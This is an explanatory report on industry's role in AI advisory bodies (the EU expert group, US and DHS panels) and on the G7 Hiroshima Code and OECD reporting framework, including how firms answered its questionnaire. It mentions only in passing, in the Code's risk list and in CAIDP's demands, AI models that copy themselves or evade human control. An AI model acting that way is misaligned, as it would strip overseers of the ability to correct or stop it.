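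A company that breaks one of the bans can face a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The deletions of 2019 therefore did not keep these subjects out of the law, but they may have helped industry by delaying it. The bans took effect in February 2025, almost six years after the guidelines. Klöver and Fanta also report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear of finishing the guidelines late. They thought the suspension suited Digitaleurope and its members. *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Molavi Vasse'i, 2019), a law journal article, made the same charge, and its full title calls the guidelines a "procrastination" of effective law enforcement. Nobody can say how soon the EU would have legislated without the group. The lawmakers who wrote the bans also had other reasons to want them, so the match between the red lines and the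 act does not show that the group caused the bans.

The EU has since separated independent expert advice from company representation, which its 2018 group had combined. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a separate Advisory Forum, whose members come from academia, civil society and industry. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that the forum has 174 members. The AI Act requires the panel's experts to be independent of AI providers. Companies can therefore argue their case in the forum, but they have no seats on the panel, which advises on which models pose the most serious risks. It is not yet clear how much influence the forum's advice will have, since both bodies began their two-year terms only in 2026.

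### The US AI Safety Institute Consortium

The US Department of Commerce launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 to support the AI Safety Institute, then a new office inside NIST. The consortium began with more than 200 members. Almost every large American AI developer joined, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, as did banks such as JPMorgan Chase, chip makers, universities and civil society groups.

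The consortium differed from the EU group in that members did not negotiate a single text. Each signed a cooperative research agreement, a standard contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner work together and the partner receives no federal money. Members could then join working groups on five subjects:

- managing the risks of generative AI
- synthetic content, such as fake images and audio
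- evaluating what models can do
- red-teaming
- safety and security

NIST published guidance on several of these subjects in 2024, including a profile of generative-AI risks in July and a report on synthetic content in November. It issued these documents under its own name, and they do not show which ideas came from the consortium, which member proposed them, or how much each company contributed.

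Membership alone is weak evidence of what a company contributes. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their 2023 promises to the White House, which included joining a forum for sharing safety information. All 16 got credit for that promise because they had joined the consortium, but the researchers found no evidence that any of them had given the government non-public information there.

That second finding is limited because the researchers counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, so they would have missed anything shared confidentially. They point out that a company may not be free to disclose what it has shared with a government. The finding does show that outsiders can confirm that a company joined, but very little about what it did afterwards.

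The institute could get private information more directly through agreements with individual companies. In August 2024 it announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. Each agreement was between the government and one company, so a developer could show officials a model without showing it to 200 other organisations, some of them competitors. Companies have good reason to prefer this for sensitive material, while a consortium of that size is probably better suited to comparing methods and collecting comments on drafts.

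The consortium outlasted the administration that created it, but its purpose changed. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a revised agreement, removing references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness and asking them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing AI systems. Under a voluntary research agreement, members that had joined to work on fairness could do little about the change except leave.

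### The Homeland Security board

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI directing the Department of Homeland Security to set up an advisory board. In April 2024 the department announced the 22-member AI Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, transport and water systems.

This board had a higher share of company members than the EU group, and they were far more senior. Thirteen of its 22 members were company executives, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia, Delta Air Lines, the oil company Occidental Petroleum and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. The other nine were three public officials, one academic, and five people from civil-rights groups, think tanks and other non-profits. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary of homeland security, said he had deliberately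 left out social media companies, so Meta had no seat.

The mix of developers and deployers suited the subject, because an airline or an energy company knows what happens when its systems fail and an AI developer usually does not. A chief executive's presence could commit a company to a result more firmly than a policy manager's could, but chief executives have little time for drafting, so their presence is little evidence of who worked out the details.

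In November 2024, the department published the board's main product, a voluntary framework that divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Under the framework, for example, developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessment of the riskiest ones, and cloud providers should watch for suspicious activity. Like Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the framework assigns duties by role and contains no penalties.

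On 20 January 2025 the new administration revoked Biden's order, and the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board, which had lasted about nine months. Operators could still choose to follow the framework, but the board could no longer revise it or ask whether anyone was using it. If an advisory body exists only by executive action, an administration can end it within a day, whereas the EU's new panel and forum are established by statute.

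### What research shows about influence

The membership lists are good evidence of access. Companies held 44% of the seats on the EU group and 59% on the Homeland Security board, while companies and industry associations held 36% on Japan's study group. But Japan, with the smallest share, adopted the lightest law, and the EU went on to write binding rules. Three cases cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that counting seats is a poor way to predict what a government will decide.

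Evidence that companies changed outcomes is harder to get. A researcher would need the text from before and after a company objected, and some reason to think that officials would not have made the change anyway. The EU group comes closest to providing this. Two members described the deletion of the red lines, and one of them named the person who asked for the first change. Outsiders have to rely on the members' word because the argument took place in private. The document was also voluntary, so the change is weaker evidence of influence on law.

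In a 2024 interview study, Wei and colleagues looked more broadly at how companies might influence US policy on general-purpose AI and whether that would amount to capture. Interviewees raised agenda-setting most often. Advocacy came up in 13 of the 17 interviews, "academic capture" (such as companies funding the researchers whom officials consult) in 10, and companies controlling what information reaches officials in nine. Seven interviews touched on officials' respect for people of high status in the industry, which is the channel most relevant to a board with many famous chief executives.

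Interviews suit the question of which channels to worry about, because policy experts see things that never appear in documents and an open conversation can bring up a mechanism that a survey would miss. But the counts show only how often people mentioned a channel, and someone may mention advocacy simply because it is easy to see. The sample of 17 was also small and not random. The interviews took place in early 2024, when the consortium was just starting and the Homeland Security board had produced nothing, so the study cannot show whether either body changed a policy.

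Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise inside government, independent funding for research, and better access for civil society. These remedies would help even if regulatory capture were rare. For example, officials who can evaluate a model themselves depend less on what its developer chooses to tell them.

Newer studies use documents instead of interviews, but they still don't establish whether companies caused changes to draft rules. Tran and colleagues studied public comments, and Birhane and colleagues counted tactics in news articles. Neither study follows a particular clause from one draft to the next to see whether it changed after a company complained.

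Governments could make that kind of study possible with little effort. If the EU group had published its successive drafts and noted who proposed each change, readers could have checked Metzinger's account against Quintarelli's. Some members would then speak less freely, and companies might send people with less authority to make concessions. Waiting a year or two to publish the drafts would reduce these problems, but anyone who wanted to object before the group finished would see the drafts too late.

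## How the G7 Hiroshima reporting framework was made and how it works

The G7 countries tried to agree on an approach to AI together, whereas the committees in Tokyo, Brussels and Washington each advised one government or, in the EU's case, one set of institutions. At the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, chaired by Japan, the leaders told their ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI because generative models had spread so quickly. They called this work the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP).

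The G7 governments wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers, then asked the OECD to design a way to monitor whether developers followed it. The OECD asked developers to help design it.

### From the summit to a code

G7 leaders issued the G7 Code of Conduct and a shorter set of guiding principles on 30 October 2023, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US non-profit that campaigns for laws on AI. In December, ministers adopted a wider policy framework that also included principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, an OECD report on generative AI and plans for joint projects.

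Governments drafted the Code with input from the OECD, companies, academics and civil society, according to *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025), a post on Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington's blog. The developer Inflection AI welcomed the Code straight away in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, praising it for building on the promises that companies had made at the White House in July and extending them beyond the United States. Inflection was one of those companies, so the Code probably added little to what it had already promised.

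The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asks organisations to take the actions it lists "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" approaches. In it, the G7 also promised to work on monitoring tools that would help organisations "stay accountable".

### The 11 actions

The Code covers the most advanced AI systems, including foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). Companies, universities, public bodies and non-profits can endorse it.

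| Action | Examples from the Code |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life | Internal tests and independent external tests, such as red-teaming, especially before release |
| 2. Deal with weaknesses and misuse after release | Rewards for people who report flaws; records of incidents |
| 3. Publish what systems can and cannot do | A transparency report for every significant new release, with red-teaming results |
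| 4. Share information about risks and incidents | Exchanges with other developers, governments, academics and civil society |
| 5. Adopt and publish governance and risk-management policies | Privacy policies; staff training |
| 6. Invest in security | Limited access to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training); programmes to detect insider threats |
| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | Watermarks; tools for checking whether a company's system made an image or text |
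| 8. Prioritise research on safety and social risks | Work on bias, disinformation and the protection of children |
| 9. Prioritise AI for the world's greatest challenges | Climate, health and education projects |
| 10. Support international technical standards | Common methods for testing, watermarking and public reporting |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | Checks on training data; safeguards for copyright |

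The first action, which is the most detailed, lists seven kinds of risk that developers should consider, including help with making biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and a chain reaction that harms a whole city. But it doesn't specify how much testing to do or what result should stop a release. Birch, the invented company whose one engineer tests for an afternoon, would fall short because it has no external testers. If it hired an external tester for one more afternoon, a reader could not point to a sentence in the Code that it had broken.

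Other actions leave companies similar discretion. Developers should watermark content "where technically feasible" and share information "as appropriate", and the Code only encourages them to support technical standards. The Code's strongest statement, which comes before the list of actions, is that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights. This resembles the red lines that the EU's expert group argued about, but the Code does not make anyone responsible for deciding when a system has crossed one.

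### Who designed the questionnaire

G7 ministers agreed in Trento in March 2024, under Italy's presidency, to develop ways of monitoring how organisations applied the Code. They gave the job to the OECD, and G7 leaders confirmed the plan at their June summit in Apulia. A G7 working group, supported by the OECD, oversaw the drafting of a questionnaire, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

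A task force of 17 organisations advised on the questions. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* names them:

- **Companies:** Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NEC, NTT, OpenAI and OpenText.
- **Research institutes:** the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and France's national testing laboratory (LNE).
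- **Non-profit:** SaferAI, which assesses how well AI developers manage risk.

Companies therefore held 14 of the 17 places, or 82%, compared with 59% on the US Homeland Security board and 44% on the EU's expert group. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the count leaves out the G7 governments and the OECD, which also had a say in the questionnaire. Even so, most of the outside advice came from companies that would later have to answer the questions.

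Officials had practical reasons for this. A developer knows which records it keeps, which terms its staff will misread and what it would refuse to publish. A form that developers cannot answer would be useless, and because filling it in is voluntary, they might ignore a form they dislike. But developers also have an interest in questions that are easy to answer well. The OECD has not said who proposed which question, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies were responsible for the yes-or-no wording that Bogen and colleagues criticised.

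### What the pilot changed

The OECD tested the draft from July to 6 September 2024 with twenty organisations from the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, the UK, Germany, Spain, Switzerland, Denmark and the Netherlands. None came from France or Italy, although both countries had organisations on the task force. Participants included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and consultancies that sell help with AI compliance.

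The G7 kept their answers confidential to encourage candour. The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) summarises the feedback and counts how many organisations made each request. The table compares these requests with the first public version.

| Request | Organisations | First public version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge repetitive questions | 14 | The G7 promised to streamline the text, but about a third of reports still referred back to their own earlier answers |
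| Allow bullet points and links | 13 | Reports could include links |
| Give clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 | No page limits |
| Explain terms such as "advanced AI systems" | 9 | The OECD defined "advanced AI systems", but very broadly |
| Fit better with other voluntary schemes | 6 | The OECD aligned the questions with several risk-management systems |
| Say how the answers would be used and shared | 6 | The OECD publishes every report in full and tells organisations to leave out confidential data |

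Companies did not get everything they wanted. Four of the 20 organisations worried about disclosing sensitive information, and some participants wanted a choice between full disclosure and publication of combined results only. The OECD chose full publication. The first version of the form also prescribed no length or format, although the requested word limits and examples would have made reports shorter, more consistent and so easier to compare. Company pressure is therefore a poor explanation for at least that weakness. Bogen and colleagues were still recommending worked examples in January 2026.

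The framework defines an advanced AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This covers almost any AI, although the Code refers to the most advanced systems. One of the first organisations to file a report was a preparatory school.

### Launch, and who filed

The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, a few days before the AI summit in Paris (OECD, 2025). Thirteen companies had already pledged to report. Seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank), and all seven had also given evidence to Japanese government panels or had staff on them. The other six were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce.

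The OECD set 15 April as the first deadline and accepted reports on a rolling basis afterwards. According to CAIDP, it published 17 reports on 22 April, including those from every company that had pledged except Amazon. By late November 2025 there were 24 reports.

Fewer than half of the 17 task-force members that had helped to design the form had filed a report, according to a count that Bogen and colleagues published in January 2026. None of the 24 reports came from France or Italy, so Mistral AI, iGenius and Leonardo were among those that had not filed.

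That count slightly understates the share of companies that took part, because it includes two research institutes and a non-profit, which may have had little to report, and lists Google DeepMind separately from Google. Without those four, 13 companies remain. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NEC, NTT and OpenAI) were in the first batch, so about half of the companies that shaped the questions answered them. The others faced no penalty for staying out. Mistral AI has since pledged to use version 2.0 of the form, which the OECD launched in May 2026.

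### Filing a report

Suppose Alder, an invented company, decides to file under the first version of the framework. It first has to check that it is eligible, which means it is based in an OECD country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body), or in a jurisdiction that has signed up to the OECD Recommendation on AI.

Alder then fills in an online form with 39 questions under seven themes:

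1. **Risk identification and evaluation:** how it classifies risks and tests for them.
2. **Risk management and information security:** how it protects data, privacy, intellectual property and its own systems.
3. **Transparency reporting:** what it publishes about its systems.
4. **Governance and incident management:** how it trains staff and responds when something goes wrong.
5. **Content authentication:** how users learn that they are dealing with AI or with AI-generated content.
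6. **Research and investment:** what it spends effort on to make AI safer, including on environmental risks.
7. **Human and global interests:** how it supports digital literacy and beneficial uses of AI.

Some questions ask for a yes or no, with an optional box for explanation, and others are open-ended. Alder decides whether to describe the whole company or one model, and how much detail to give. The OECD supplies a Word copy so that legal, security and research staff can prepare answers together. In its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* instructions, the OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours, depending on how easily a company can gather the information. That seems too low for a large developer whose lawyers will want to read every answer before publication.

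When it submits, Alder attests that the report is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the report in full on its website. To stay listed, Alder has to complete the form again at least every 12 months, and the OECD may ask for more submissions in between.

### What the OECD checks

The OECD Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, checks three things about each report:

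- The organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction.
- It has answered every question.
- Supporting material, such as links, is accessible.

The Secretariat does not assess or verify the substance of any answer. Inside Global Tech described this limit when the framework launched in February 2025, so it has been part of the design from the start.

Suppose Birch also files a report and falsely claims that it spends six weeks testing each model. The Secretariat would publish the claim next to Alder's true one, because Birch answered all 39 questions and its links work. The Secretariat would notice if Alder's link to its testing policy were broken. Even the check for completeness is fairly loose, because several published reports answered some questions with "not applicable".

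The OECD reserves the right to request supporting information, which it will not publish. In principle it could ask Birch for test logs. But the Secretariat has said it will not judge the substance of reports, so it is unclear what it would do with the logs.

Auditing even a few dozen companies would need engineers, access to unpublished models and a standard to audit against, which the Code does not provide. Companies might also hesitate to volunteer for an inspection that their competitors could avoid by not taking part. But the Secretariat could still help readers without a full audit. Bogen and colleagues suggest that reports show which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, who reviewed them, when, and what they found.

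### What the HAIP Brand means

An organisation that commits to the Code and completes the form is listed under the "HAIP Brand", and the OECD shows the organisation's name, logo and report on its website. The listing means that the organisation has publicly promised to follow the Code and has described how it says it keeps that promise. It is not an endorsement of the organisation or its AI systems, or a certification that the organisation complies with the Code.

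A buyer could easily mistake a logo on the website of a respected international body for a quality mark, and a sales team has little reason to correct the mistake.

The OECD can also remove an organisation from the listing. The rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* allow this in four situations:

- The organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction.
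- It has not completed the form for more than a year.
- It does not reply in time to a request for an additional submission.
- It acted in ways that do not match its report, or knowingly gave inaccurate information.

The last of these is the nearest the framework comes to enforcement, but the rules do not specify who would investigate. The Secretariat does not check substance, so evidence against Birch would have to come from a former employee, a journalist or a regulator. Even then, the OECD "may" delist the company but is not obliged to. Delisting would embarrass a firm that advertises its HAIP report to customers, but it would matter little to one that nobody had noticed on the list.

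### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

Japan wanted support for the process beyond the G7, so in May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that back it. The group had 66 member countries and regions in March 2026, according to CAIDP. Member governments do not have to make their companies report.

Bogen and colleagues found that organisations from 13 countries could not file reports under the framework even though their governments had joined the Friends Group. These countries included Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The researchers were unsure about three of the 13 (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus), which might qualify through the EU. They recommended opening the framework to organisations from every Friends Group country.

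The Partners' Community is for companies and other organisations. Japan announced it in Tokyo in February 2025 with 16 founding members, and it had 38 by March 2026. Its members include developers such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, international bodies such as the World Bank and the OECD, and a few non-profits, including CAIDP and SaferAI. Members help Friends Group governments put the process into practice and encourage developers to report.

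A company can therefore help write the questions, answer them, and then promote the scheme to governments and other companies. This could be a conflict of interest, but partners have been more willing to report than task force members were. Most of the developers and deployers in the Partners' Community had filed reports by January 2026.

### What business and civil society want from it

Business at OECD, which represents national business federations at the OECD, cautiously welcomed the framework the day before the first deadline. Business at OECD (2025) called it "a promising potential tool" for coherent global governance and said that a common format could make companies' risk measures easier to compare. It stressed that companies share information voluntarily and at their own discretion, and did not mention outside checks. The framework appeals to its members mainly because a company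 that operates in many countries would rather meet one set of expectations than a different set in each.

Companies still make this argument. Jiji Press' *Japanese, U.S. Biz Leaders Call for AI Governance Cooperation* reports that in October 2026 two councils of Japanese and American business leaders urged both governments to promote AI risk management based on the Hiroshima process and warned against a fragmented system that "stifles industry-led innovation".

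CAIDP, which describes itself as one of the first civil-society members of the Friends Group, also supports the framework but wants it to lead to law. In June 2025 it told G7 leaders that the process marked "critical progress" and that the first company reports were a meaningful step towards accountability. But it said voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It asked the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable rules, ban AI uses that violate human rights, and require developers to shut down systems that evade human control.

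The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, takes a position in between. Its Bogen study, produced with Brookings, would keep reporting voluntary but recommends stronger incentives, such as having governments and large customers consider good reports when they choose suppliers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, and one co-author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. The study still recommends that companies report more detail, including figures and audit results.

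The G7 has so far stayed with the voluntary approach. Two weeks after CAIDP's appeal, its leaders launched a plan to speed up AI adoption and said they would use the Hiroshima process to build trust in AI. In December 2025, ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand.

Business groups and CAIDP mostly disagree about what should follow the Code. The text partly supports CAIDP, because in it the G7 told organisations to act while governments worked on more lasting approaches. But the G7 also let each jurisdiction apply the actions in its own way, and it never promised that the lasting approaches would be laws.

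## What companies reported under the Hiroshima framework, and whether it can be compared

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025, the first year of the Hiroshima framework. One of the framework's aims was to let readers compare how organisations reduce AI risks. Researchers who studied the reports learned a lot about how companies organise their safety work, but had trouble telling which companies had stronger practices. By the end of September 2026, 31 organisations had filed under version 2.0 of the questionnaire.

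### Three studies of the first year

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analyses the first 20 reports for the OECD, covering each of the framework's themes from risk identification to research spending. When it came out, the OECD (2025) highlighted that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risk, such as red-teaming and AI tools that help staff understand a model's behaviour. The evidence is the companies' own descriptions, so a more cautious reading is that many companies say they are developing such methods. The OECD runs the framework and wants companies to join, which gives it some reason to present the results favourably.

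In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues interviewed staff who had written the reports at 11 of the first 19 organisations to file, for 30 to 45 minutes per company. They promised anonymity and asked people to speak for themselves rather than their employers, which probably made the answers franker. But staff from several companies sometimes shared a session because of scheduling, and they may have been more guarded in front of one another. In June, most of the interviewees met government officials and academics at the University of Tokyo to discuss the findings.

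Seven of the 11 companies interviewed were Japanese, four were American, and all were large. The eight organisations that the researchers could not interview included Anthropic and all five filers with fewer than 250 employees. The interviews are therefore poor evidence about small firms, which the OECD later tried hardest to attract.

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. Besides surveying 110 people, they interviewed people who had helped design the framework or had worked for civil society groups or for large developers and deployers. The two earlier studies covered only organisations that had filed, so Bogen and colleagues sought out people who had not filed or knew little about the framework.

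The survey respondents were recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample consists of people who saw the request and chose to reply. Researchers were the largest group. About half of all respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. Awareness among AI companies and their customers in general is probably lower.

### What the reports contained

The 24 reports total 500 pages, according to the page counts in the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. The shortest, from the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI, has 9 pages, and Microsoft's has 60. Half of the reports have 17 pages or fewer. The nine Japanese reports range from 10 to 18 pages, and the American reports from 10 to 60.

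A report's length was a poor guide to the organisation's size. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22 pages, while Anthropic wrote 10. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, filed the second-longest report at 43 pages, even though it marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

The reports also differed in scope. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined company policies with documentation of specific models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. Comparing two reports may therefore mean comparing one company's general policy with another's tests of a single model.

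Bogen and colleagues found some patterns by type of company:

- **Developers of large general-purpose models** tended to rely on documents they had already published, and were vague about how their policies work in practice.
- **Enterprise technology companies**, which sell to other businesses, wrote detailed technical reports about their safety teams and automated testing.
- **Telecoms and IT services companies** described how they fit AI into existing systems such as ethics committees and legal review, but wrote little about the risks of the most advanced models.
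- **Smaller developers** often gave detailed answers about testing and thin ones about who is responsible for what. Some used the report partly as an advertisement.

Most organisations did not clearly separate measures already in place from those they were planning or piloting. If the invented company Alder writes that it "uses outside testers", a buyer needs to know whether it does so now or plans to next year.

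The reports also contained few numbers. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, names in one answer some of the measures the company uses, such as how often its systems flag a model's output and how performance differs between demographic groups. The answer gives no values for these measures and refers readers to OpenAI's research page and its system cards, the documents it publishes about individual models.

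OpenAI was more specific about how it tests. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. These figures are useful because other developers could report the same kinds of figures for their own models. But they don't show how often the red-teamers' attacks succeeded or what OpenAI changed afterwards.

The OECD's questions caused some of these problems. One question asked about risk metrics and their caveats, ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and rewards for people who report them, so companies could reasonably concentrate on different parts of it. Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed said the intent of some questions was unclear and they did not know how much detail to give.

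### One question, three answers

The first question in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asked how each organisation defines or classifies types of AI risk, such as "unreasonable risks". OpenAI and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI both answered it in April 2025.

OpenAI described two methods. The first is its Preparedness Framework, a company policy for rating how dangerous a model's capabilities are. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a model rated "High" or further develops a model rated "Critical".

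OpenAI's second method sorts risks by type, such as compliance, security and reputation. Staff judge how likely each risk is and how much harm it could do, then classify it as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable. OpenAI also lists eight areas that get particular attention, including privacy, bias and help with chemical or biological attacks.

KDDI (2025) starts from its published AI principles for the group, classifies risks by use case, and takes account of Japanese and international guidance. Under this kind of method, the same model might count as low-risk when it helps staff search internal documents and higher-risk when it handles customer complaints.

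OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies models, while KDDI's method classifies uses. Both choices make sense. OpenAI sells access to its models to customers whose uses it cannot all foresee, so it has to consider what a model could do if misused. KDDI can decide which of its own services will use AI.

Critics could also quote this answer against OpenAI if it released a "High" model without adequate safeguards.

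But the reader cannot tell which company is more careful. OpenAI's answer does not explain what a model must be able to do to count as "High", who decides, or whether any model has reached that level. A reader also cannot convert ratings from one method to the other. Using a fairly weak model to screen job applicants would be a serious risk under a method that classifies by use, but would raise little concern under one that looks only at capabilities. OpenAI's second method does consider where a product will be used, but its answer gives no examples to compare with KDDI's. The OECD does not verify answers, so the reader has to trust that both companies follow the methods they describe.

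OpenAI and KDDI have different roles, so perhaps no form could make their reports easy to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly, so their reports should be easier to compare, but Anthropic (2025) answered the same question in one sentence that refers readers to its Transparency Hub, a section of its website. Of the 39 answers in its report, 36 refer readers to the hub, and only a few of those add any explanation. In one that does, about staff training, Anthropic writes that all employees learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, when they join.

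A hospital choosing between the two developers would get little help from their forms. It would do better to read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which are already public. The OECD's form would add little beyond a list of links, and companies can change the linked pages at any time. A reader who opens Anthropic's 2025 report in 2027 may not be able to find out what the company was telling people in 2025. For this reason, Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies answer within the form, even if they have to copy and paste from other documents.

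Anthropic's short answers are not evidence of weak safety work. Bogen and colleagues observed that companies with the most scrutiny and the most staff to write answers may give less detail on an open-ended form because they already manage a large set of published documents. Even so, a reader of the OECD's website can learn more about the testing practices of some small consultancies than about Anthropic's.

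To get comparable answers from all three companies, the OECD would have to ask about something they have in common. It could ask, for example, when a risk classification last led the company to delay, change or cancel a release, and who made that decision. OpenAI and KDDI could both answer this even though they classify different things.

### Why companies file reports

Ema and colleagues found that companies were writing for five different audiences.

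| Audience | What the company hopes to gain |
| --- | --- |
| International bodies such as the G7 and the OECD | Visibility, and recognition that it follows international norms |
| Ministries, regulators and legislators | Trust, and influence over future rules |
| Business customers and technical partners | Clearer contracts and agreement about who is responsible for which risks |
| The general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs | Trust and a stronger brand |
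| The company's own employees | Shared understanding of how the company governs AI |

Differences in audience explain some of the variation between reports. A company that writes for its customers' engineers will describe test procedures, while one that writes for students will explain basic ideas with familiar examples. Ema and colleagues proposed that each organisation name its main audience at the start of its report. This would take almost no effort and would help readers see why two reports differ, but it would not make the reports easier to compare.

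Companies describe their motives more grandly in public. In the University of Tokyo's *Practical AI Governance from the Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), a flyer for a guide to reporting, Microsoft mentions advancing "shared international norms" and KDDI says that trustworthy AI is essential to its vision. NTT says more specifically that it regards managing AI risk as "not a competitive area but a collaborative one". A company that holds this view has a reason to publish its methods for others to copy, and less reason to want a ranking.

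The benefit companies claim most consistently is internal. Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed said that preparing a report made departments work together and agree on who was accountable. The University of Tokyo's *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (2026), which grew out of the same project, therefore advises companies to involve management, technical staff, lawyers, communications, human resources and frontline workers.

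Companies benefited from reporting partly through the work it required. Several Japanese companies said that explaining the process to other departments and coordinating their answers was a significant challenge. Other companies could mostly reorganise information they had already published, and probably learned less from reporting.

This internal benefit is plausible, and two studies reported it independently. But the evidence comes from the staff who did the work, and people tend to think well of a project they have just finished. Nobody compared how the companies managed AI before and after they filed. A company could also get most of the benefit by filling in the form without publishing it, so internal coordination is a better argument for the questionnaire than for public reporting.

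Customers are the other main beneficiaries that companies and researchers mention. Bogen and colleagues list what a buyer could use: red-teaming methods, test results, known limits of a system, evidence of outside audits and information on where the training data came from. The first reports were vague about most of these. None of the three studies tracked purchases to see whether buyers read the reports or changed their minds because of them.

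Companies can get publicity from the framework even if nobody reads their reports. OpenText (2026), a Canadian software company, announced on 29 May 2026 that it had joined, and described the framework as a way for organisations to "demonstrate alignment" with the G7 Code of Conduct. That overstates what an unverified report can do. OpenText had helped to design the first questionnaire but filed nothing in the first year. The OECD published OpenText's first report in October 2026, four months after the announcement.

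Several interviewees told Ema and colleagues that neither their coworkers nor outsiders understood the framework well. One thought that interest from shareholders and institutional investors could be a strong incentive. Ema and colleagues suggested appealing to investors, who have pushed companies to report on their environmental and social records in the past. They also suggested an annual summit in Hiroshima where companies could share what they had learned.

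### The dispute over ranking

At the June 2025 meeting in Tokyo, Ema and colleagues presented criteria for evaluating the reports, along with a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly. The researchers largely agreed with the objections and argued that the framework should be used to credit companies for being open, not to judge which company is best.

One of their arguments against a ranking is that companies would leave. Filing is voluntary, so a company that expects to rank near the bottom can avoid embarrassment by not filing. The ranking would then cover only companies that expected to do well, and the public would learn nothing from it about the rest.

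Another argument against scoring companies is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming for it. Suppose a rating agency gave companies one point for every kind of safety test they described. Birch, Alder's careless counterpart, could quickly raise its score by describing more tests without running them. Ema and colleagues warned auditors, rating agencies and journalists that simple scores could lead companies to focus on raising them, making AI development less transparent.

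They also thought that a single scale would be unfair because industries and cultures differ. Companies used even common words such as "safety" and "quality" with different meanings, so a scorer might reward companies for their choice of words. Ema and colleagues planned to address this by offering companies a glossary.

Most of the people who objected to the ranking worked for companies that would have appeared in it. They had an interest in avoiding it, so their objection is weak evidence that ranking is a bad idea. It is better evidence that companies would leave, since some of these people would help decide whether their company filed again. That evidence is still limited, because it is much easier to tell a researcher that a ranking would put you off than to explain to customers and journalists why you have stopped reporting.

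A framework without comparison might also keep weak companies and lose strong ones, because strong practices earn little credit when outsiders cannot recognise them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The only way to find out would be to publish scores and see which companies left, and the OECD has little reason to risk that while participation is still small.

The OECD could ask every developer the same detailed questions without scoring or ranking the answers, and leave readers to make their own comparisons. Some of the companies wanted more uniformity. After reading one another's reports, several interviewees suggested a word or page limit, and one participant thought the framework might need some consistency to stay credible.

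Goodhart's law is also less of a problem when an answer is hard to fake. If the OECD asked which outside organisation tested a model and on what dates, some companies might hire outside testers just to have an answer, which would be a good result. A company could still lie, but the testing organisation could contradict it. The dispute depends heavily on verification, because a score based on unchecked claims mostly rewards good writing. Ema and colleagues agree that checking reports for accuracy is essential, but suggest that external audits might work better outside the framework.

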